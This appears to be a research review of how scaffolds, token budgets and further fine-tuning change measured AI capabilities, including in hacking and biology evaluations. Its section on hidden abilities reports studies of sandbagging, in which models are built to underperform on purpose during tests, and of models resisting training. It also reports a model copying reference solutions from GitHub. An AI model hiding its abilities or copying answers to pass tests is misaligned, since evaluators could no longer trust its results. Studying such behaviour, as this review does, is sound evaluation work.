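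Larger token budgets helped less in other cyber tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a simulation of which completed runs would still have succeeded with smaller budgets. Nearly all the successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the limit to 5 million added almost nothing. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, yet a larger budget barely helped it. Hitting the limit therefore doesn't show that a model was about to succeed. However, a test that stops at 5 million tokens would miss the gains AISI saw between 10 and 50 million.

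*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack with defence. On Cybench, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, where the agent investigates an intrusion by searching security logs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some models that scored lower. Extra spending often went on more searches after the agent had overlooked the field that mattered.

### Two scores for Astra

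The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple, unfamiliar games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for the model in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls the first its Standard harness. It is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Both harnesses were run at six levels of reasoning effort:

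| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model hardly needed to reason more, and the cost at maximum effort fell from $26,098 to $17,332. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, but the two headline scores stayed the same.

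Part of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% may come from wasted moves in games that the model did solve. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the benchmark's launch that each level is scored by dividing the human's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the marks.

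OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and its history compacted. With those two changes, it also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra later showed the same pattern.

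OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and deploys them that way in ChatGPT. The 37-point gain surprised outsiders who had tested the model in a more restrictive scaffold, but it would not have surprised an evaluator at OpenAI who had tested a checkpoint in the company's usual setup.

### Where a better scaffold hardly helped

In February 2026, METR used its own suite of tasks to check whether its plain scaffolds underestimate models. Many people had assumed they do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and others choose among them.

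METR then used bootstrapping, recomputing the time horizons on many random resamples of its data, to see how far the results depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR had first given Opus 8 million tokens per task, then tried 32 million in case Claude Code needed more. The time horizon barely changed.

Earlier informal checks with several other models hadn't shown major gains either, but the test doesn't rule out a modest one. Neither difference in the test was statistically significant, and METR thought its versions of the two commercial scaffolds could do moderately better with small changes. METR also used ordinary GPT-5, although a version trained for Codex existed. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still be a large change for someone watching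 a capability threshold.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also found that the scaffold made little difference on 642 software tasks. They ran three models whose weights anyone can download, each in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered a single tool, for running commands, and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffold, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

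Most of these scores were above 90%, which leaves little room for a scaffold to improve them. But Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 hard tasks, of which GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44 in the three scaffolds, so the lack of room can't be the only reason its results were steady. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 29, 21 and 32 of the hard tasks.

The same seems to hold outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that the choice among three open scaffolds had only a modest effect on the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.2's work on investment-banking tasks, but a substantial effect on how long the work took.

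### Why the results disagree

The weak-baseline explanation fits much of the evidence. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 removed memory that Astra normally has. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which has the model take every action by writing Python code, seems to have suited some software tasks poorly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports from HAL's data that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with that scaffold and 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming, while GPT-5 scored 12% and 46% respectively. METR's baselines, by contrast, were scaffolds it had long used and improved.

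A minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands gets nearly as much out of a model as a full framework, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds. In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. Performance suffers when a scaffold lacks something the task requires, such as memory when the task is too long for the model's context.

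A gain over a weak baseline still matters for safety if testers used that baseline. Someone who judged GPT-5 by its 12% score would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do. Better testing would have prevented that mistake, though, without anyone having to predict a new invention.

Some scaffolds succeed because they are fitted to one benchmark. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game in a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a concession that the original test put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Under Chollet's distinction, the gain in the Duke test is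 weak evidence of the model's general ability, while Astra's gain from preserved reasoning counts.

Tools can also raise a score by letting the model look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some of the gains on older software benchmarks may come from this kind of copying.

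It is less reassuring that a scaffold is fitted to a single task when that task is the dangerous one. An attacker who wants to break into one kind of industrial controller doesn't need the scaffold to work on anything else, but does need a way to practise. The Duke harness shows how much someone can gain when the practice game and the real one are the same.

The type of task probably explains why METR and AISI got different results from longer runs. METR quadrupled the budget on software tasks and saw almost no change, while AISI increased it fivefold on hacking tasks and saw models complete new ones. A hacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt worked, whereas a programmer who has misunderstood the specification can work for days without finding out. Model generation is unlikely to explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 dates from the same period as the newer models in AISI's study.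 AISI itself cites METR's results as a sign that the gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its average score. Two scaffolds with equal scores may each solve tasks that the other can't, in which case a tester who runs only one will miss some of what the model can do. The paper also measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Its estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the 0.15 estimate is very uncertain.

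Training models to act as agents has probably made elaborate scaffolds less useful, much as training them to reason made step-by-step prompts less useful. A model that has practised long tasks plans and checks its work unprompted, so a simple loop is often enough. The same training seems to make longer runs more useful, because a model that can recover from mistakes can use the extra time. These effects would explain why METR found no benefit from Claude Code, while AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

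Such training may also tie a model to the scaffold it practised in. Astra did badly without its usual memory. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code, and one possible reason is that the model and scaffold were trained together. This evidence is circumstantial, because none of these experiments compares versions of the same model with and without agent training.

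### Are the gains from scaffolds shrinking?

The survey gives the simplest evidence that they are. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Percentage points exaggerate the change, because a model that already succeeds three-quarters of the time has less to gain. A fairer comparison asks what share of the failures the better scaffold removed. The last two rows below use figures that Zhang and colleagues collected from other sources:

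| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 33.6% | 53.6% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | SWE-bench | 73.2% | 77.6% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 24% |

By this measure, the gain on SWE-bench fell by about half, whereas in raw points it fell by more than three-quarters. Even the remaining 16% may be too high, because it mixes results from two models. The other benchmarks differ too much to establish a trend, but they show that later models still gain from better scaffolds. The GPT-5.4 result came from a system that automatically improved a scaffold that already worked well.

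Zhang and colleagues think the gains will last. They argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines whether the model gets feedback on a mistake in time to fix it. That is a good argument for having some feedback, but it doesn't establish that an elaborate scaffold will beat a plain loop, which already gives the model the result of every action.

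Zhang and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Pro is also less striking than it looks, because models at the top of a leaderboard are close together by selection. Six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another, while changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues say that it would count against their claim if an experiment varied both factors and found that models matter more than scaffolds. Dan and colleagues' experiment fits that description fairly well, and in it the model explained about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold. But one of its three models, Inkling, is noticeably weaker than the other two, which increases the variation explained by the model, so the result is evidence against the general claim but does not refute it.

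In programming, where developers now have several good general scaffolds, the gain from switching between them seems to have shrunk since 2024. Starace's harder questions and Astra's two scores are good reasons not to assume the same for every task. The gain from larger token budgets appears to be growing, at least in hacking. A developer that stopped worrying about scaffolds because of the programming results would still need to test much longer runs.

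### From ordinary benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

Hacking is the one dangerous capability for which researchers have measured these effects directly. When AISI estimates cyber time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that results remain comparable over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, even with the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. The published trend therefore measures how fast models are improving under fixed conditions, but understates what any of them could do for an attacker with a larger budget.

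AISI's simulated networks are also easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. Longer runs would probably add less against defenders who react to failed attempts. The measured gains should carry over best to attacks that can be rehearsed offline, such as searching a copy of some software for flaws, because no defender is there to react to failed attempts.

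There is much less evidence for biology. In AISI's tests, models with web search and laboratory software were given only high-level instructions and could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They still struggled to complete a design, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI credits tool use with considerable progress on such tasks, but it doesn't report how the same models did without the tools, so these results don't show how much the tools added.

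Ordinary benchmarks could overstate or understate how much scaffolds add in areas such as biological design and attacks on industrial equipment. They may overstate the gains because laboratory work gives an agent much slower feedback than a software test does. But the small gains in recent programming tests come from a field where companies have spent years improving their standard scaffolds, and far fewer people have done that in these other areas. The first group to try seriously might get a jump more like the one on SWE-bench in 2024 than the near-tie METR found in 2026.

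## How much does further fine-tuning add?

Fine-tuning adds a great deal to a raw base model, but usually much less to a model that its developer has already post-trained well. Most of the direct evidence comes from METR's work on GPT-4 in 2024 and OpenAI's work on its gpt-oss model in 2025. In both cases, the researchers tried to improve a competently trained model and got modest gains. Neither study rules out larger gains from someone with better data or more time.

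### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published rough estimates of how much OpenAI's post-training had added to GPT-4 and how much outsiders could add afterwards. The estimates were meant to help set a safety margin for gains made after a model is tested. METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, questions that needed web research, and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

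| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Many tools and a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points before rounding. METR got a similar increase when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent, so on these tasks post-training helped about as much as moving to a new generation of model.

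METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a reward model. The reward model was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings to score possible actions. At each step the agent proposed eight actions and took the one with the highest score. These changes together added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points.

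METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it, because a raw base model is a poor guide. It also concluded, more tentatively, that a model with competent agent training is hard to improve dramatically.

METR gave reasons why its figures might overstate the differences between its agents. It had picked tasks of a difficulty that would separate the agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so more effort might have raised that model's 5%.

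Other choices could have made the figures too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities (only two of the 195 were hacking exercises), and OpenAI's training may have left more room for improvement there. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. METR also left out several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations.

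METR fine-tuned the copy that judged the actions but not the model that proposed them, so the 8 points came from a better scaffold and a trained judge. They are weak evidence of what further training of GPT-4 itself would have achieved. The 26 points came from training, but in a run that OpenAI could watch.

### Do METR's conclusions still hold?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly through reinforcement learning, which strongly supports the warning about base models. But a brief fine-tune before testing, like the one ZGCM-1's makers gave each checkpoint, can't substitute for months of reinforcement learning that the developer hasn't done yet.

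The training before reinforcement learning also affects how much a model gains from it. In *MiST* (2026), a model given extra mid-training on cybersecurity was a better starting point for reinforcement learning on three security tasks than the original base model. The paper connects this with earlier findings that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a model can already almost do. A checkpoint may therefore be more likely to improve suddenly at a task it completes once in 50 attempts than at one it never completes.

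The evidence on well-trained models is more mixed. METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds again found little to gain, but specialised training can still help. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks by about 6 to 10 points, with the largest gain from 39.4% to 49.1%. It also raised scores on two general question-answering benchmarks by 36 and 45 points. These gains are measured against the team's own earlier checkpoint, after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much anyone could add to a leading company's finished model.

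The improvement AISI saw between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview is a better reason to doubt that further training adds little to a strong model. Few outsiders have Anthropic's resources, so METR's conclusion may still hold for a small team working for a few weeks, but not for a company willing to pay for another serious training run.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights and train them further. Tests on the released version alone would not have shown how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to try to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.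 They did not release the resulting models.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

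In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four, by one point. On other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. That rise overstates the gain in knowledge, but the zero would have been badly misleading as a safety result because an attacker can also remove the refusals.

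The fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it had hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had not refused any of the hacking tests. Browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and more practice on hacking did not fix these habits.

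Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several attempts, but none raised the hacking score by more than four points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. This result contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

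This is the best evidence so far that a well-funded attacker would gain little hacking ability by fine-tuning an already well-trained model. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt may have fallen short. Their training data was small and left out important skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did no additional pretraining, which might have supplied knowledge the model lacked. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do without gpt-oss.

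The timing of the test is encouraging. Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final checkpoint, which shows that a developer can look for a worst case before the model is finished. They could also have found a dangerous result while OpenAI still held the only copy.

Few other developers seem to have done the same. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Their survey mainly covers work up to 2025, but a comparable public study of a 2026 model is hard to find. The small gain in hacking may not carry over to newer models, because they have general agent skills that gpt-oss lacked. A model that manages its time well might gain more from specialist training.

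Some developers now publish weights in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before wider access, with the full weights published last. It also recommends fine-tuning attacks as a necessary test before an open-weight release. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, co-wrote the framework.

### Can fine-tuning reveal a hidden ability?

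Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. If a model's score jumps after it trains on a few good answers, it probably had the ability already. To check how well this works, researchers build models with hidden abilities that they know about.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

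Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations worked much less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed well below their hidden level, however many answers they were trained on. This is a serious difficulty for tests of future models, because if a model is better at some task than any person or earlier model, nobody can supply a demonstration at its level.

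If evaluators can still recognise a right answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In the experiments, this recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that it had few successes to learn from. The same problem could affect an honest model that has the knowledge for a task but almost never tries the right approach.

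In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they hid an ability during tests. A second team had to work out which ones. Without training the models, it classified one of the five correctly. When it could train them, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

Yet fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do after a little training, not why it failed before.

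The choice of task mattered in both sets of experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Taylor and colleagues also had no success training on tasks where the models were already performing at full ability. An evaluator worried about biology should therefore fine-tune on biology tests rather than assume that training on programming will reveal every hidden capability.

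Artificial locks may be easier to break than natural ones. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock them as models locked afterwards. Both sandbagging models in the contest were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. A model that resists training could also defeat such a test. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility with models built for the purpose.

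Even a perfect test for hidden abilities would leave out abilities that someone could teach the model later. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish hidden abilities from newly taught ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures how much of a model has to change. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma model through a small set of added parameters. Updating 5% of these was enough to make Gemma express emotional distress, a known hidden behaviour, about as strongly as updating all of them. Gemma needed updates to at least 25% of them to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence.

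If dangerous abilities followed the same pattern, a developer could estimate whether a checkpoint was close to having one. So far the evidence is about habits of speech, which are much simpler than planning an attack on a network.

### Who can do what with a model

How much capability anyone can add to a model after release depends on their access to it. Some companies offer their models only through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's computers and returns its output.

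| | Developer | API customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change prompts, tools and scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | By any method | Only as the service allows | By any method |
| Continue pretraining | Yes | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Return to earlier checkpoints | Yes | No | Only if they also have those copies |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | Yes | Not on outside computers |
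| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

METR's access when it tested GPT-4 fell in the middle column, although it also had the base model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API may also be able to weaken its safety training. But the developer can inspect the training data, watch how customers use the fine-tuned model and close their accounts.

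None of these controls works on someone who has the weights. They can switch off any filters supplied with the model and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, fine-tune it for harmful uses. They can also go well beyond fine-tuning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built from the published weights of Kimi K2.5. Its makers continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset, mostly of code, then trained it as an agent with reinforcement learning. In a smaller trial with another model, they found that continued pretraining improved results after reinforcement learning.

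Someone who does this is repeating the stages in which a developer would normally look for warnings, but out of the original developer's sight.

Most people couldn't run such a project. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. But if one group does the difficult work and publishes the altered weights, ordinary users can download them, provided they can afford to run the model.

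A model may be harder to fine-tune for harm if it never learned the dangerous material. Tse and colleagues report that models pretrained without hazardous texts resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards only after pretraining. The results depend heavily on how developers filter the data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found no clear drop in its biology scores. A search tool can also supply some of the missing facts.

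Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep improving the model indefinitely. When a developer retires a model that was available only through an API, customers can no longer fine-tune it or build better scaffolds for it. But people can apply techniques invented years later to a downloaded copy, which also becomes cheaper to run as computers improve. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025 but can't take back its release of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote.

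Stolen weights raise the same problem, possibly with a more capable model. The thief might lack the developer's software and expertise but could train the model just as freely, and the developer might not know that a copy existed.

Old weights become less attractive as newer models overtake them. An attacker in 2030 would probably prefer a good model from 2030 to an improved gpt-oss, so the extra harm from the old copy may be small. But if developers stop publishing their strongest models, the last capable open-weight release could remain the best starting point for years. And an attacker who wants only one dangerous ability can use any model that further training can make good enough at it, even if better models are available.

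## How much of the progress since 2023 came after pretraining?

Much of the progress since 2023 came after pretraining, mostly through developers' own post-training, but nobody can give a reliable percentage. The best-studied gain came from training models to reason at length. One rough estimate equates this gain to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but it covers only a few models, tested on maths and science. Even with perfect data, the share would depend on how one divides credit between pretraining and post-training, since each makes the other more effective.

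### A common unit for different improvements

A web browser might raise a model's score on factual questions by 10 points, while a better prompt raises its maths score by 5. Nobody can tell from the points alone which improvement is larger, because a point may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on the other. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

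1. Measure the score p of a model that used training compute C and doesn't have the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model that used the same compute and does have it.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, the small tool-using model, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and learning to use the tools added only about 0.1% to that. On benchmarks of facts, maths and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 21 times as many operations to train (about 3.1 × 10²³). A model without tools would have needed even more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so Davidson and colleagues give the gain as over 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement.

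Step 3 is the hard one because there is often no plain model with a convenient score to compare. Researchers then have to estimate C′ from a curve of score against compute. In one project, a better way of training a checker for maths solutions raised the score by 8 points, while 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

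### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to more than a dozen enhancements that other researchers had published by late 2023. Most were worth over 5 times the training compute on some benchmark, and some over 20 times, usually with a one-time cost below 1% of the original training. These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
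|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Browsing the web (WebGPT) | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 maths solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times higher |
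| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Several techniques are free to set up but expensive to use. The expense matters to a company with millions of customers, but much less to someone who needs one dangerous answer.

The individual figures are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on the papers that introduced each enhancement. The inventors of a technique have an incentive to report the benchmarks on which it does best, which makes the gains look larger. But most of the estimates are lower bounds, so the true gain on those same benchmarks may be higher, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

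A huge compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM, and estimated that fine-tuning plus majority voting improved its score on a maths benchmark as much as multiplying training compute by 1,200,000 would. They considered some of these estimates implausible. Their figure for step-by-step prompting is probably also too high, because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

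It is also unreliable to multiply the gains together. Two enhancements each worth ten times the compute would be worth a hundred times together only if their benefits didn't overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together.

The survey is good evidence that, on particular tasks, cheap techniques could improve performance as much as a far larger training run. It can't show how much they contributed to progress overall, and it predates the reasoning models that changed the field a year later.

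### What was reasoning training worth?

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's written reasoning, so that it could usefully think for much longer before answering. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve f to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, so that f(C) is the expected score of a model with pretraining compute C. It used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, p*. Dividing that amount by the pretraining compute C of GPT-4o, the model from which o1 probably started, gives a compute-equivalent gain of f⁻¹(p*)/C. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9. Across several pairs of models and two maths benchmarks as well,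 Epoch AI's central estimate was about 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

A 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. All three are roughly a three- to fourfold reduction per year. At that pace, the tenfold gain would take about two years.

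The estimate depends on guesses about which models are related. OpenAI might have built o3, one of the reasoning models in the analysis, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Developers also improved their pretraining methods over the same period, which changes the curve. Epoch AI thinks ignoring this might make its estimate too low. Some models may have seen test questions during training. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score implies a huge difference in compute, which probably contributes to the estimate's wide range.

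Reasoning training raised scores on most benchmarks. Among those for which Epoch AI had scores from both reasoning and ordinary models, about 10% showed essentially no gain, and most of the others showed gains of more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models were barely better than ordinary ones at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, but they were much better at competition maths. The 10% figure may make the gain look more general than it is, because benchmarks tend to have answers that software can check, and reasoning training works best on such problems.

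### Better training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor, and it also writes much more before answering. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. With 3.7's extended thinking turned off, its improvement over 3.5 should come from training alone. Turning it on adds the effect of longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from training multiplied by about threefold from longer thinking.

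In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this overstates the effect of training. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 wrote about twice as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the improvement attributed to training came from longer answers. Epoch AI had mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord included it in the calculation. He plotted 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens and drew a line through them. The vertical distance from 3.5's score up to that line is the improvement from training at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

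| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound but limited. It covers one pair of models from one company, and a straight line can't describe scores all the way to 100%. When he tried S-shaped curves on Mock AIME, the effect of training at equal reasoning length was still much smaller than the effect of longer reasoning.

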